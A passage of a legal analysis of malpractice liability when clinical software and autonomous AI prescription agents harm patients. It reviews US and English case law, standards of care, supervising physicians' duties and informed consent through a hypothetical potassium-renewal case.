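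His point about the staff is the strongest because it casts doubt on whether better software would have changed the outcome. The correct time on the second screen is weaker evidence for Cerner. A doctor could easily miss a warning in the last of 30 entries, below the part of the list shown in full, and a jury could reasonably blame the list's designer as well as the surgeon who did not scroll down. Wilkinson himself accepted that Virginia law does not require a plaintiff to rule out every other cause.

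The decision is unpublished, so it is not binding precedent. The court also did not decide whether the testimony of Lowe's experts would be admissible at trial.

### Skounakis v. Sotillo: a program that recommended drugs

In New Jersey, Dr Melissa Sotillo, an obstetrician and gynaecologist, treated Michelle Skounakis for weight loss by following a computer program from a company called Dr. G's. Skounakis had already taken phendimetrazine, an appetite suppressant. When she stopped losing weight after almost six months, Sotillo followed the program and prescribed Cytomel, a thyroid hormone that carries the strongest type of US drug warning against using it for weight loss. Skounakis died of a blocked coronary artery within fifteen days.

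Her husband sued Sotillo, her practice and Dr. G's. His main expert, the cardiologist Bruce Decter, said that the two drugs together had caused the death and that both the doctor and the program had fallen below the standard of care. The trial court excluded Decter's testimony. It considered him unqualified to judge Sotillo's work as a general practitioner, and unqualified to criticise the program because he was not a software expert. Without his testimony, the husband had no evidence of negligence, and all the defendants won summary judgment.

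In *Skounakis v. Sotillo* (2018), the New Jersey Appellate Division reversed this decision for every defendant and sent the case back for trial. The judges reasoned that Decter was criticising the program's choice of drugs, a medical question that a practising doctor can answer without knowing how the software works. His lack of experience with weight-loss treatment might make him less persuasive to a jury, but it did not disqualify him. Because Sotillo's prescriptions had followed the program, Decter could also testify that the negligence of Dr. G's had caused the death.

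The opinion binds only the parties. Weiss (2018), in *Malpractice by a Computerized Decision-Support Tool?*, points out that the judges did not say whether a program has a standard of care, or what a patient must prove about causation when the program advises only the doctor. They also did not consider the learned-intermediary doctrine. If Dr. G's had told Sotillo to read the drug labels, she would have found the warning there, and the company could argue that it had done its duty.

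### Rulings from 2025 and 2026

No American court appears to have published an opinion in 2025 or 2026 that decides who is liable when an AI system harms a patient during treatment. Healthcare Brew (2025) reported in April that there had been no notable malpractice suits over AI. Physicians Practice (2026) wrote in May that the central unresolved question in health technology liability was still who is responsible for an algorithm's part in a bad outcome.

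Some recent cases are less relevant to clinical AI than they sound. In July 2026 a federal judge in Mississippi dismissed part of a suit against the maker of a robotic system that guides surgeons. According to Mealey's *Miss. Federal Judge Trims Claims Against Surgical Robot Maker But Allows Amendment* (2026), the judge held that the injured man's failure to cite the state's product liability statute was not fatal to his claims. That ruling concerns how to draft a complaint, and robotic guidance need not involve AI. *Lokken v. UnitedHealth* and *Barrows v. Humana*, two pending cases that Law360 lists, are suits against health insurers over coverage, not treatment. In *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal judge in Florida let product liability claims proceed, but the case involved a companion chatbot.

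### Why reported cases are a poor sample

Few malpractice claims produce an opinion that a lawyer can cite. *AMA Research on Claims Shows 'Broken' Medical Liability System* (Claims Journal, 2026) reports that most claims between 2016 and 2024 were dropped or dismissed before trial. Others end in settlements, which create no precedent, and the parties often keep the terms secret. In *Lowe*, the hospital and the surgeon's employer settled, so the opinion that lawyers now cite on Cerner's liability does not rule on whether either of them was negligent. If hospitals routinely settle and vendors contest the claims, a search for similar cases could make suits against vendors look more important than they are in practice.

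Reported cases also lag years behind the technology. Sampson died in 2015, and the Alabama Supreme Court ruled in 2023. Taylor was injured in 2016 and won his appeal in 2022. At that pace, a patient harmed by an AI agent in 2026 might wait until 2033 for an appeals court to rule, and the ruling might decide only whether the case goes to trial. The three leading cases involve older software, and in each one a clinician could have looked at the output and done something else.

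Insurers see claims long before courts publish opinions, so their data could help fill the gap. But the most often quoted figure, a 14 percent rise in malpractice claims involving AI tools between 2022 and 2024, is of little use. Risk & Insurance's *Malpractice in the Digital Age* (2025) attributes it to "internal insurer data" without naming the insurer, explaining what counts as involving AI or giving the number of claims, which could have risen only from seven to eight.

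### Applying the rulings to the potassium case

*Lowe* would help the patient most, although no court has to follow it. The vendor in the potassium case will blame the laboratory for not sending the abnormal result, the hospital for not connecting the agent to outside records, and the physician for not reading the list of renewals. Under Keenan's reasoning, the patient has to show that a flaw in the agent was one of the necessary causes to get to trial against the vendor, but she does not have to disprove the vendor's claims about the others. Like Virginia, many other states allow an injury to have more than one legal cause, so this argument should work in those states too.

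The distinction between the hospital's default and Cerner's screen also helps the potassium patient. Suppose the hospital chose how old a potassium result the agent could accept, while the vendor built the agent to give no sign when outside results were missing. The hospital's choice would not excuse the vendor's design, and a government certificate might not either if the agent fell short of an industry standard. But Lowe's experts could rely on published standards for how software presents information to a human user. The potassium patient would need a comparable standard for software that acts before anyone looks at a screen.

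The reasoning about warnings applies if another hospital had already told the vendor that its agent missed outside laboratory results. A warning could not have helped a physician who saw renewals only after the agent had made them, but it might have led the hospital to connect the laboratory's records or stop the agent from renewing spironolactone.

*Skounakis* makes it easier for the patient to choose an expert, because a doctor could testify that renewing spironolactone on a potassium result several months old was unsafe without explaining how the agent works. The patient would still need a technical expert to show why the newer result never reached the agent. Causation is simpler in one respect than it was for the Skounakis family, because the agent sent the prescription itself, without a doctor choosing to follow its advice.

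The vendor would rely on *Sampson*, and probably on a contract clause that leaves all medical decisions to the hospital's doctors. The clause in HeartWise's licence matched what happened at the clinic, where doctors were supposed to interpret the results and decide what to do next. In the potassium case, the same clause would attribute to the doctors a decision that none of them made. A court could still enforce it between the vendor and the hospital, but it is a weak reason to find that the vendor owed the patient no duty of care. To avoid the mistake in the widow's complaint, the patient should allege from the start that the agent's rules and design were unsafe, and find an expert who will say so.

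In *Sampson*, the court rejected the negligence claim against HeartWise partly because the claim concerned medical care and HeartWise was not a health care provider. If an Alabama judge applied that reasoning literally to an agent that renews prescriptions, the vendor could escape a negligence claim because its product had done a doctor's work. The judge could avoid this strange result by pointing out that in *Sampson* there were doctors to sue for the same failures. The fraud ruling is unlikely to help the patient, who asked her own health system for a renewal and may never have seen the vendor's advertising.

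None of these opinions settles whether the supervising physician was careless. Booth approved the orders, Sotillo wrote the prescription and one of the clinic's doctors reviewed Sampson's report, so each made a decision that an expert could criticise. The physician in the potassium case made no such decision, so a court would have no precedent for deciding what competent supervision required.

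## Setting the standard of care

No precedent covers AI agents, so a court would have to judge the potassium case by the general rules for setting the standard of care. American courts disagree about whether doctors' customs set that standard or are only evidence of it.

### Custom and reasonable care

For most of the twentieth century, doctors met the standard of care by following the customary practice of their profession. Peters (2024) quotes the torts scholar William Prosser, who called this a privilege that the law usually denies to other groups. The parties prove a custom through expert witnesses. New Jersey judges, for example, tell jurors to compare the defendant with the "average physician" and to learn from the experts what that physician would do, according to Healthcare Perspectives' *A new standard of care for medical liability* (2025).

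Under the alternative, reasonable care, the court asks what a doctor should have done. Negligence law already treats most other trades this way, as Froomkin, Kerr and Pineau explain in *When AIs Outperform Doctors* (2019). Their main example is *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a case about two coal barges that sank in a storm off New Jersey in 1928. The two tugs involved had no working radios, so their crews missed the storm warnings. Tug owners had no general custom of carrying radios, but Judge Learned Hand found negligence anyway, because a radio was cheap and "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices.

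Hand later turned this reasoning into a formula. A person is negligent for skipping a precaution that would have cost less than the expected loss it prevents, meaning the probability of the injury multiplied by the size of the loss. Suppose a fresh potassium test costs $30 and removes a 1 in 10,000 chance of a $3 million injury. The expected loss is $300, so renewing the drug without the test would be negligent even if every clinic did it.

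Courts have seldom gone that far with doctors. The famous exception is *Helling v. Carey*, decided in Washington State in 1974. Barbara Helling lost much of her sight to glaucoma at 32. Her ophthalmologists had not measured her eye pressure in time because the profession did not routinely test patients under 40, whose risk was about 1 in 25,000. The state's supreme court held them negligent even though they had followed the custom. Justice Hunter wrote that the test was inexpensive and harmless and involved no judgment.

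That reasoning is based on the cost of one test, but doctors would have had to test about 25,000 young patients to find one case, and false alarms would have led to further tests. In *Glaucoma* (1996), more than twenty years later, the US Preventive Services Task Force still found too little evidence to recommend for or against routine screening in primary care. The year after the decision, Washington's legislature passed a statute to restore the old rule, and no other state has formally adopted the court's approach, according to Brandon J. Broderick's *Helling v. Carey*, a law firm's account. AI also costs little per use, so a judge could make the same mistake by considering only that cost.

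Still, a milder form of the reasonable care standard has become more common. Healthcare Perspectives reports an estimate by Peters that about 40 percent of states use reasonable-care language. In May 2024, the American Law Institute's members approved the medical malpractice volume of its *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*. The volume defines the standard as "the care, skill, and knowledge regarded as competent among similar medical providers" in similar circumstances.

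*A New Legal Standard for Medical Malpractice* (*JAMA*, 2025) describes the Institute's restatement as a shift away from custom. The shift is modest because, although a court may reject a custom that falls short of competent care, other providers still determine what counts as competent. The Institute's commentary also calls *Helling* "anomalous". A restatement has no force until a court adopts it, and according to Healthcare Perspectives, there were no known reported opinions on this one as of March 2025.

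Under the Institute's rule on clinical guidelines, a provider who followed an authoritative guideline can use it as evidence of reasonable care, but a patient cannot use a guideline to prove a breach. If a guideline called for more frequent tests in the potassium case, the patient would still need an expert to testify that competent doctors test that often.

### From permitted use to a duty to use AI

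At first, doctors have no duty to use a new technology. Under a custom standard, they risk liability by using it, because a patient who is worse off can argue that they departed from normal practice. Once enough competent doctors use the technology, experts can defend either choice. Later, an expert may be able to say that no competent doctor would have failed to use it.

David Simon, a law professor at Northeastern University, told Physicians Practice that the last step depends on how widely a field has adopted the technology. He expects it to happen gradually and in certain subspecialties. Under a reasonable-care standard, that step could come sooner, because a court doesn't have to wait for most doctors to adopt a device that is cheap and clearly better.

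New technologies have become part of the standard of care at different speeds. Froomkin and colleagues cite a claim that courts required X-rays for fractures "very quickly", but some of the cases they cite suggest a slower pace. In 1910 a Washington court would not treat the lack of an X-ray as conclusive, because witnesses said doctors used X-rays only "as a matter of extreme care". In 1928 an Oregon court accepted that failing to X-ray an injured eye could be enough to support a claim. Automated defibrillators became standard for first responders about a decade after the first clinical articles about them.

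Electronic fetal monitoring shows the risk of making a technology the standard of care too early. Initial studies suggested that it would halve both deaths during labour and cases of cerebral palsy. Later studies undermined those predictions, but juries kept finding doctors liable, and hospitals still use the monitors in about 85 percent of US births.

Most clinical AI is not yet established enough for clinicians to have a duty to use it. Few physicians in the AMA's 2026 survey reported using it to help with diagnosis. Agents that act alone are even less established, since Utah had to suspend its licensing rules before one could renew prescriptions. Nobody could fault the hospital in the potassium case for lacking such an agent. The dispute is over whether a competent hospital would have let one renew this drug.

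### The argument that doctors will have to defer

Froomkin and colleagues expect that a duty to use AI would cause harm in the long run. They argue that once a machine is demonstrably better than doctors at diagnosis, a patient will have a strong claim against a doctor who makes a mistake without using it, or who overrules it and is wrong. They therefore expect doctors to defer to the machine, and hospitals to need and train fewer specialists.

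Eventually, most of the records available to train new systems would describe patients diagnosed and treated by machines. If a system were consistently wrong about some set of symptoms, nobody would have tried a different approach, so the records would not reveal the mistake. To prevent this, Froomkin and colleagues would make meaningful participation by a doctor part of the standard of care. They accept that this would be expensive, because hospitals would pay for both the machine and the doctor.

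Their premise is now realistic for some tasks. Berz (2026), in *Medical negligence in the age of statistically superior AI*, cites a study of 2,100 written cases in which groups of AI models were more accurate than 85 percent of doctors. But Berz, who writes about English law, denies that better average accuracy creates a duty. A doctor can't tell from an average how reliable a tool is for a particular patient, and other researchers found that some hospital models missed up to two-thirds of critical injuries. Berz would impose a duty only after an institution had endorsed the tool and doctors had enough information to interpret its results. These conditions would probably do more to delay the outcome that Froomkin and colleagues fear than to prevent it, since institutions are likely to endorse the tools that perform best.

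American law would also delay a duty to use AI. Courts generally protect doctors who follow a respectable minority of the profession, so a doctor could keep working without AI for some time after most colleagues had adopted it. Under the Institute's rule on guidelines, a patient could not prove a breach just by showing that a medical society had recommended the tool.

Malpractice law may not be the main reason that doctors lose their role. Froomkin and colleagues concede that cost could have the same effect, and Utah let an AI agent renew prescriptions without a lawsuit forcing it to.

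The concern about missing data is more persuasive, and it applies to the potassium case. If an agent renews spironolactone without asking for new tests, there will be fewer results that could reveal its reliance on outdated ones. The proposed remedy also has some support, because the study of written cases found that doctors and AI together were more accurate than either alone. But the physician in the potassium case participated only nominally, so a court would have to decide what counts as meaningful participation.

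### The English tests

English courts start from *Bolam* (1957), in which a patient was severely injured during electroconvulsive therapy without relaxant drugs or restraint. He lost because doctors differed over whether to use them. Under the resulting test, a doctor is not negligent if a responsible body of medical opinion accepts the practice. In *Bolitho* (1997), the House of Lords held that this opinion must have a logical basis. A judge can therefore reject an outdated practice even when experts defend it, which is a limited version of the power that Hand used against the tug owners.

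English judges give guidelines more weight than the American Law Institute would. Berz notes that a doctor who departs from a guideline must explain why or risk a finding of negligence. An English patient in the potassium case could therefore rely directly on a guideline about how often to test.

In July 2026 the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, an industry-led body that promotes English law for technology, published *Liability for AI harms under the private law of England and Wales*, a legal statement by Lavy, Munden and colleagues on non-deliberate harm from AI under existing law. The statement's conclusions do not bind courts, but Legal Futures reports in *Lawyers “could be negligent” for failing to use AI* that, according to the Taskforce, judges have directly adopted its earlier statements.

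The UK Jurisdiction Taskforce applies ordinary negligence law to professionals who use AI. Courts would still hear experts on what a reasonable professional would have done, and the answer would be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific", according to Clyde & Co's *UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Statement on Liability for AI Harms* (2026). Mills & Reeve's *FutureProof* (2026) lists ways a professional could be negligent, including failing to investigate a system, understand its limits, test it for the task or keep enough human oversight.

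A professional could also be negligent for not using AI. The drafters give the example of a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is highly effective at finding tumours and available at reasonable cost. Clyde & Co, a law firm, expects *Bolam* to remain the test in such cases. Under that test, the radiologist would have a defence if a responsible body of radiologists also worked without the system and could logically justify doing so.

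All this assumes that a professional used the tool and that a court can judge that use. Clyde & Co points out that if a clinician reasonably relied on AI output that was wrong, the defence will be that the clinician was not negligent. The drafters see less of a problem for NHS trusts, because trusts owe patients a duty that they cannot delegate. A trust therefore could not escape liability for a defective diagnostic tool by blaming its developer. A court would still need some way to decide whether the tool's output fell short of the required standard.

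### Yardsticks for an agent that acts alone

A court could measure an agent's conduct in at least four ways. No leading case chooses between them, and in the potassium case they lead to different results:

| Yardstick | Question for the court | Likely result in the potassium case |
|---|---|---|
| Reasonable clinician | Would a competent clinician handling renewals have sent this one? | Breach, if competent clinicians would have wanted a newer test |
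| Reasonable agent | Would a competent renewal agent have sent it? | No breach, if similar agents also lack outside results |
| Error rate | Does the agent make fewer dangerous errors than clinicians? | No breach, if its overall record is better |
| Defect test | Was the product defective? | The patient can win if a safer design was available, whatever clinicians do |

Comparing the agent with a reasonable clinician lets a court use existing experts and customs, and it gives the patient the same protection whether a clinician or an agent handles the request. But it is hard to decide how much that clinician should be assumed to know. The vendor would argue for a clinician with only the agent's information, and would repeat the Utah officials' argument that clinicians often renew drugs with no more than that. The patient would reply that a clinician who suspected a gap in the records could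 call the laboratory or order a test. The patient's argument is stronger, because people chose not to give the agent either option.

Holding an agent to the standard of a human doctor may also be too lenient. Counsel's *AI new frontiers in clinical negligence* observes that negligence law assumes people make mistakes and does not expect perfect clinical judgment. That allowance makes sense for a doctor's isolated misjudgment, but an agent with a bad rule repeats the error for every patient the rule applies to.

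*Algorithmic Authority & the Clinical Standard of Care* (Aiersilan, 2026) proposes judging the physician and the AI together as one responsible unit. This depends on a physician reviewing the AI's output before anyone acts on it, so it offers little help when the physician never saw it.

**Reasonable agent.** Comparing an agent with other agents would work better in a mature market. If most agents refused to renew spironolactone without a recent result, one that renewed it anyway would fall short, even if many doctors were equally careless. In 2026 there are few agents to compare. Doctronic's agent may renew spironolactone after asking the patient about tests, and the vendor in the potassium case could cite it as evidence that its own design is normal. A new industry could then set its own standard by being uniformly careless, which Hand refused to let the tug owners do.

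A standard based on error rates has some appeal when an agent handles thousands of similar requests. Mills & Reeve suggest that DERM, a tool that can discharge patients from an urgent skin-cancer pathway with limited human input, arguably carries no greater risk of a missed diagnosis than human assessment. But someone has to choose the acceptable rate. In *Damned if you do and damned if you don't* (2024), Sir Geoffrey Vos, then head of civil justice in England and Wales, asked how a court would accept a system that is 99 percent accurate and reject one that is 95 percent accurate, and added that accuracy does not fit on a linear scale.

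An overall rate can also hide a danger to a small group. Suppose an agent and a group of clinicians each handle 100,000 renewals, including 1,000 for spironolactone:

| Dangerous errors | Agent | Clinicians |
|---|---|---|
| Spironolactone renewals | 50 | 10 |
| All other renewals | 50 | 290 |
| Total | 100 | 300 |

The agent makes a third as many errors overall but is five times as dangerous for patients on spironolactone. Counting errors separately for each drug would show this difference, but the result would still depend on what counts as an error. Agreement between physician and agent, the measure Utah uses for Legion, would not catch an error that both made because neither had seen a test result.

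Even a well-chosen error rate does not show that the agent handled a particular patient's request properly. If a low error rate were a complete defence, a hospital with a very safe agent would not be liable for a mistake that any doctor would have caught. Error rates are better evidence of whether the hospital was reasonable to deploy the agent.

**Defect test.** A court could also do without a standard of care and ask whether the product was defective, for example because a safer design would have blocked spironolactone renewals without a recent result. The patient could then win even if most clinicians would have renewed the drug. However, the court would be assessing the product rather than her care, so the product might pass if the vendor had supplied such a block and the hospital had switched it off. In England, strict product liability probably would not apply to the agent, since Mills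 & Reeve report that the Taskforce's drafters think it does not cover pure software.

For a claim against the hospital, the best minimum standard is the care a reasonable clinician would provide. The patient asked her health system for a renewal and did not agree to accept less care because software handled the request. The renewal also went out under a physician's name. The American Law Institute counts a provider's statements about its level of care among the relevant circumstances. A hospital that advertised that physicians supervised its renewals would therefore find it hard to argue for a lower standard.

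The minimum standard may have to rise as agents improve. If ordinary agents routinely search every laboratory's results in seconds, a hospital whose agent fails to do so should not avoid liability by showing that a busy doctor would have missed the result too.

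## Judging the clinician who accepted, overrode or never saw the action

A hospital held to the standard of a reasonable clinician may still try to blame the physician named on the renewal. The physician's negligence depends on whether they approved the renewal, stopped it or never looked at it. The best-known analysis of physicians' liability for AI covers only the first two cases.

### The eight cases of Price, Gerke and Cohen

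In *Potential Liability for Physicians Using Artificial Intelligence*, Price, Gerke and Cohen (2019) imagine an AI that recommends either the usual dose of a chemotherapy drug or a much larger one. They predict these results for their eight scenarios:

| AI recommends | Is it right? | Physician | Patient | Physician liable? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard care | Yes | Follows | Does well | No |
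| Standard care | Yes | Rejects | Injured | Yes |
| Standard care | No | Follows | Injured | No |
| Standard care | No | Rejects | Does well | No |
| Nonstandard care | Yes | Follows | Does well | No |
| Nonstandard care | Yes | Rejects | Injured | No |
| Nonstandard care | No | Follows | Injured | Yes |
| Nonstandard care | No | Rejects | Does well | No |

Four of the eight patients are injured, and the physician is liable only for the two who received nonstandard care. The AI's advice makes no difference to these predictions, which depend only on what treatment the patient received and whether it caused harm.

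This follows from the definition of breach, because a doctor who gives competent care is not negligent when that care fails. The safest way for a physician to use AI is therefore to confirm a decision already made, according to the article as reported in Ridley's *4 steps for physicians to influence AI legal issues*. In Medical Economics' *Inside AI malpractice law*, Gerke said the rule may discourage doctors from following AI advice that is correct but unusual.

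The predictions could change as AI becomes part of standard care. According to HealthExec, Price and colleagues expected following AI to become a defence well before rejecting it became grounds for liability. *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?* (Tobia, Nielsen and Stremitzer, 2021) suggests that mock jurors are already more forgiving of doctors who follow unusual AI advice than the matrix predicts.

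### Where the matrix stops working

The physician in the potassium case neither followed nor rejected any advice. If silence counts as following advice and spironolactone is standard care for heart failure, the matrix predicts no liability. But the patient is complaining about the missing blood test, not the choice of drug. If standard care includes a recent test, the renewal was nonstandard and the same silence makes the physician liable. The matrix cannot settle the case until someone decides what the physician's silence means.

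The matrix also treats the decision as a single moment. When an agent acts first, a physician can still call the patient or the pharmacy, but calling becomes less useful with each day after the action.

Overriding an agent's action also differs from rejecting a recommendation, after which the doctor chooses another treatment. A doctor who cancels a renewal may leave the patient without a drug that helps her heart. A court would have to consider what the doctor did next, such as ordering a blood test and supplying enough tablets to last until the result arrived. In *Are AI tools putting you at risk for lawsuits?* (Shryock, 2026), the health lawyer Dan Silverboard advises doctors to record whether they followed the AI and why.

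### Whether a named supervisor owes a duty

The patient's own doctor clearly owes the patient a duty of care. A physician whom the hospital merely assigned to the renewal list will argue that they had no treatment relationship with the patient and therefore owed no duty. Courts have considered this argument in cases about doctors who supervise nurse practitioners and residents (doctors in specialist training).

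The argument succeeded in Indiana in 2013. A nurse practitioner who had a written agreement with a physician had provided all of a patient's care. Horty Springer's *Harper v. Hippensteel (Summary)* explains that the state's Court of Appeals found that the physician owed the patient no duty because they had no relationship.

Two years later, the same court ruled for a patient's mother who conceded that there was no treatment relationship and sued for careless supervision. Dr John Collip was paid to oversee nurse practitioner Dena Barger's prescribing. He had agreed to review at least 5 percent of her charts every week but admitted that he never did so. He also had agreements with eleven or twelve other nurse practitioners and worked ninety hours a week in family practice. Barger's patient Robert Ratts died in 2009, partly from a mixture of drugs. Collip had never seen him or his records, although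 the clinic's prescription forms carried Collip's name.

In *Collip v. Ratts*, Judge Baker (2015) held that Collip owed Barger's patients reasonable care in carrying out the agreement. Baker reasoned that without this duty supervisors would have an incentive not to look at charts, and that the legislature had not intended them to be "mere rubber stamps". But supervisors do not guarantee the work of the people they supervise. If Collip had reviewed the agreed share of charts and seen nothing troubling, he would not have breached his duty, even if Barger's negligence had harmed a patient. The court did not decide whether Collip had caused the death.

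Baker also relied on a general rule of tort law. A person who undertakes a service that they should recognise as necessary to protect others must perform it carefully if, for example, carelessness would increase the risk of harm or someone relies on the service. This rule fits a physician who agreed to review the agent's renewals. It is a much weaker basis for holding a physician liable when the hospital used their name without asking, unless the physician found out and let the practice continue.

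Other states set different limits on liability. Virginia's highest court dismissed a claim against an on-call doctor over the supervision of two residents, according to MDedge. Minnesota's highest court found a duty when a physician advised a nurse practitioner about her patient, because the patient would foreseeably rely on the advice. Miller (2020), in *Torts*, criticises that rule as too broad. Even that rule might not help the potassium patient, since the physician gave no advice for her to rely on.

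Doctronic's terms could make the physician's duty easier to prove in Utah. *The First AI Drug Prescriber* (2026) describes the company's agent as prescribing without physician involvement, but under the terms each renewal counts as a named physician's practice of medicine. A physician who accepted payment to appear as the prescriber would find it hard to argue that a contract between the company and its patients cannot create this duty.

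### Approving one renewal at a time

A physician who approves each renewal before the agent sends it has the same duty as any other prescriber. Most legal experts hold the professional responsible for the final decision when AI only assists, according to *Ethical and Legal Challenges of Partially and Fully Autonomous AI in Healthcare*. Silverboard told Shryock that several states have adopted this position through statutes or their medical boards.

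To prove that the physician was negligent, the patient must show that a competent doctor would have checked something that this one did not. The agent's mistake is not enough. If the approval screen showed a potassium result dated several months earlier, the patient's expert could say that a competent doctor would have noticed the date and ordered a new test.

The physician might compare the agent to a laboratory. Doctors ordinarily rely on laboratory results without repeating the test, which is reasonable unless something looks wrong. The comparison supports relying on the potassium value itself, but it is less convincing as a reason to assume that no newer result exists, because a laboratory reports on the sample it received, while the agent selects which results to display.

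The physician has a better argument if the hospital required them to use the agent. Mansi, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Drawing Out Legal Risks*, asked eight US lawyers to analyse hypothetical cases about medical AI. In a case about translation software, the lawyers expected a doctor to investigate the tool less if the workplace had required it. That could excuse a physician for not studying how the agent searched for records, but not for ignoring an old date on the screen.

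### Approving sixty at once

A clinician who approves renewals in a batch owes the same duty as one who approves them singly, because each approval authorises a drug for one patient. Batch approval also makes a breach easier to prove from the review log, for example if the clinician approved sixty renewals in ten seconds when a proper check of each takes two minutes.

The physician would probably answer that colleagues do the same. In a state where custom sets the standard, that could be a complete defence if competent doctors do work this way. Elsewhere a court could reject the custom, as Hand did with the tug owners' custom. A jury could also blame the software. In *Lowe*, the surgeon approved thirty orders together, and the court allowed a claim that group approval was a design defect.

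A physician could reasonably approve low-risk renewals in a batch if the software separated them from renewals of drugs that need blood tests. *The Clinician's Veto* (LaRocco, Tan and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes sorting cases by the agent's confidence. The agent would act alone only when it was confident and would refer other cases to a clinician. Its confidence would have to be calibrated, so that when it reported 90 percent confidence, it was right about 90 percent of the time.

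This sorting might not have helped the potassium patient. An agent without the newer result could have been confident in the old one, and her renewal would then have gone out without review. The sorting would have to treat an old or missing test as a reason for doubt.

### Reviewing after the agent has acted

A physician who agrees to review completed renewals must do so with reasonable care. Failing to read the list would usually be a breach, as would ignoring an obvious danger in it. It is harder to say how soon the physician must look. As a rough comparison, Indiana requires nurse practitioners to send the supervising doctor records of their prescribing within seven days. The potassium patient had her cardiac arrest on the ninth day, so a physician who reviewed the list within a week could still have called her.

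A week may be too long for an agent with a known weakness. In *Mozingo*, a North Carolina case, Dr Richard Kazior was on call at home to supervise obstetrics residents. They phoned him when a baby's shoulder became stuck, and delivered the baby before he reached the hospital, allegedly with severe injuries to the baby. Three heads of department testified that supervisors could stay at home unless they anticipated a specific problem. The family's expert replied that Kazior should have called at the start of his shift, because the mother had diabetes and other known risk factors.

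In *Mozingo v. Pitt County Memorial Hosp., Inc.*, Justice Mitchell (1992) held that Kazior owed the baby reasonable care in supervising the residents because Kazior had formally admitted that he was responsible for them that night. A jury would have to decide whether he was careless to stay at home. In the potassium case, the patient could argue that a physician who knew the agent could not see outside laboratory results should have read spironolactone renewals the same day.

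### Actions the physician never saw

In Phase Three of Utah's plan, physicians review only a small sample of renewals. Under *Collip*, a physician who reviewed the agreed sample and found nothing wrong would have a good defence, even if the agent then injured a patient outside the sample.

In *Mozingo*, Mitchell held that a contract that provides for careless supervision does not protect the supervisor, at least when the patient never agreed to it. The potassium patient could therefore argue that a 5 percent sample is inadequate for a drug that needs blood tests. This is fairer to her than limiting the physician's duty to what the contract requires, but it is harsh on a physician who had no say in the sample. Courts have also seldom discussed adequate supervision in detail, according to AANS Neurosurgeon, so there is little guidance on what counts as enough.

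Juries can be severe with supervisors who were absent. MDedge's *Malpractice risks for docs who oversee NPs or PAs* describes a New York case in which a physician assistant diagnosed a patient's leg pain as a muscle strain and discharged the patient without a physician's evaluation. In 2016 the jury held the supervising physician 40 percent liable for a $7 million judgment, or $2.8 million.

Comparisons between AI agents and residents or physician assistants have limits. A resident can recognise an unfamiliar problem and phone for help, but an agent may not flag a gap that nobody designed it to detect. Human assistants also carry their own legal responsibility, while liability cannot shift to software. A founder of the nurse practitioner profession told The Hospitalist that liability can shift to nurse practitioners in states that no longer require physicians to oversee them.

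The fairest claim against a physician who never saw the renewal is therefore based on what the physician knew about the agent in general. Collip noticed that Barger was prescribing a lot of narcotics and suggested a seminar, but never followed up. A physician who repeatedly saw old blood tests in the sample and told nobody would be in a similar position. If the hospital never sent a list and the physician never agreed to supervise, the patient probably has no good claim against the physician.

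### When the patient must be told

Before treating a patient, a doctor must explain the treatment's important risks and the alternatives so that the patient can give informed consent. States differ on whether doctors must disclose what a reasonable patient would want to know or what doctors usually disclose. Because this law developed mainly around operations and drugs, it does not clearly require doctors to tell patients what software they used.

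Some statutes require disclosure of AI use to patients, including the Texas law on AI in diagnosis and treatment. Silverboard told Shryock that practices elsewhere have to consider whether the law requires disclosure, and whether to disclose voluntarily or in a privacy notice. The lawyers Mansi and colleagues interviewed thought a patient might have a consent claim against a doctor who did not explain a tool's risks, although a form the patient had signed with the hospital might make separate consent unnecessary.

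The case for disclosure is strongest when an agent acts without review. *Invisible Agents, Uninformed Patients* (2026), a paper on diagnostic agents in sub-Saharan Africa, raises the problem of consent when patients may not know AI is involved. A patient who thinks a doctor reviewed her renewal has little reason to ask whether anyone checked her blood test. A hospital should tell patients when an agent can act without a doctor's approval, and must not suggest that a doctor reviews each renewal if none does.

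To win a consent claim, the potassium patient would also have to show that the information would have changed what happened. A general notice that the clinic uses AI probably would not have helped. If the hospital had told her that the agent could not see outside laboratory results, she might have mentioned her recent test. However, her consent to the use of an agent would not excuse negligent treatment.

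### Blame for the nearest human

*The Doctor Will (Still) See You Now* (Aránguiz Dias, Jafari and colleagues, 2026) describes a "double bind" in which US physicians bear responsibility both for following harmful AI advice and for ignoring helpful advice. *Algorithmic Authority and the Clinical Standard of Care* describes the same problem.

This overstates the problem under current law. In the matrix, a doctor who provides standard care is never liable, even for ignoring nonstandard advice that would have helped. If the law changes in the order that Price and colleagues expect, doctors will for a time be able to defend either following or ignoring such advice. They would face a real bind only if courts punished them for not using AI while still blaming them when it was wrong.

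The complaint is stronger for agents that act. The hospital and the vendor decide what the agent can do, but the physician's name is on the prescription. Madeleine Clare Elish calls a person in this position a "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash. LaRocco and colleagues expect clinicians to keep signing off on agents' actions, at least nominally, which would leave them liable for actions they cannot properly check. Health professionals interviewed for *Healthcare Professionals’ Perspectives on Agentic Artificial Intelligence in Clinical Work* described delegating tasks to agents while remaining responsible for the consequences.

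LaRocco and colleagues surveyed 136 US prescribers, who assigned more responsibility for bad outcomes to organisations than to individuals. The prescribers accepted more responsibility themselves when the agent had referred the case to a clinician. They had an interest in the answer, so the survey is better evidence of what clinicians would accept than of what would be fair.

The reply is that clinicians who want to keep authority over prescribing must also check what they authorise. The AMA opposes giving AI a physician's licence, and more than 83 percent of the surveyed prescribers opposed letting AI start drugs or renew high-risk ones without sign-off. If only clinicians may authorise these prescriptions, patients can reasonably expect them to check before doing so. Collip knew that he held the "keys to the drugstore", and he was paid for supervising. Baker rejected his warning that liability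 would deter other doctors from supervising.

Axios' *Doctors argue their role in the age of AI* (2026) reports that Zeke Emanuel, a former White House health adviser, and colleagues argue that keeping humans involved may worsen outcomes as AI improves. Reviewers also get tired. These are reasons to reconsider whether a doctor should review a task at all, but they don't excuse a doctor who promised to review it and didn't. And in the potassium case, a person could have caught the error by calling the laboratory.

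The reply is fair only when the physician has real authority. Collip could have ended Barger's power to prescribe by ending his agreement with her. An employed physician who has ten minutes for sixty renewals and cannot pause the agent has much less control, and a court should expect less of them. The AMA's proposed shield would protect physicians who use AI as intended, but a physician who agreed to review the renewals and never opened the list would have trouble claiming to have used it that way.

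## How jurors judge clinicians who work with AI

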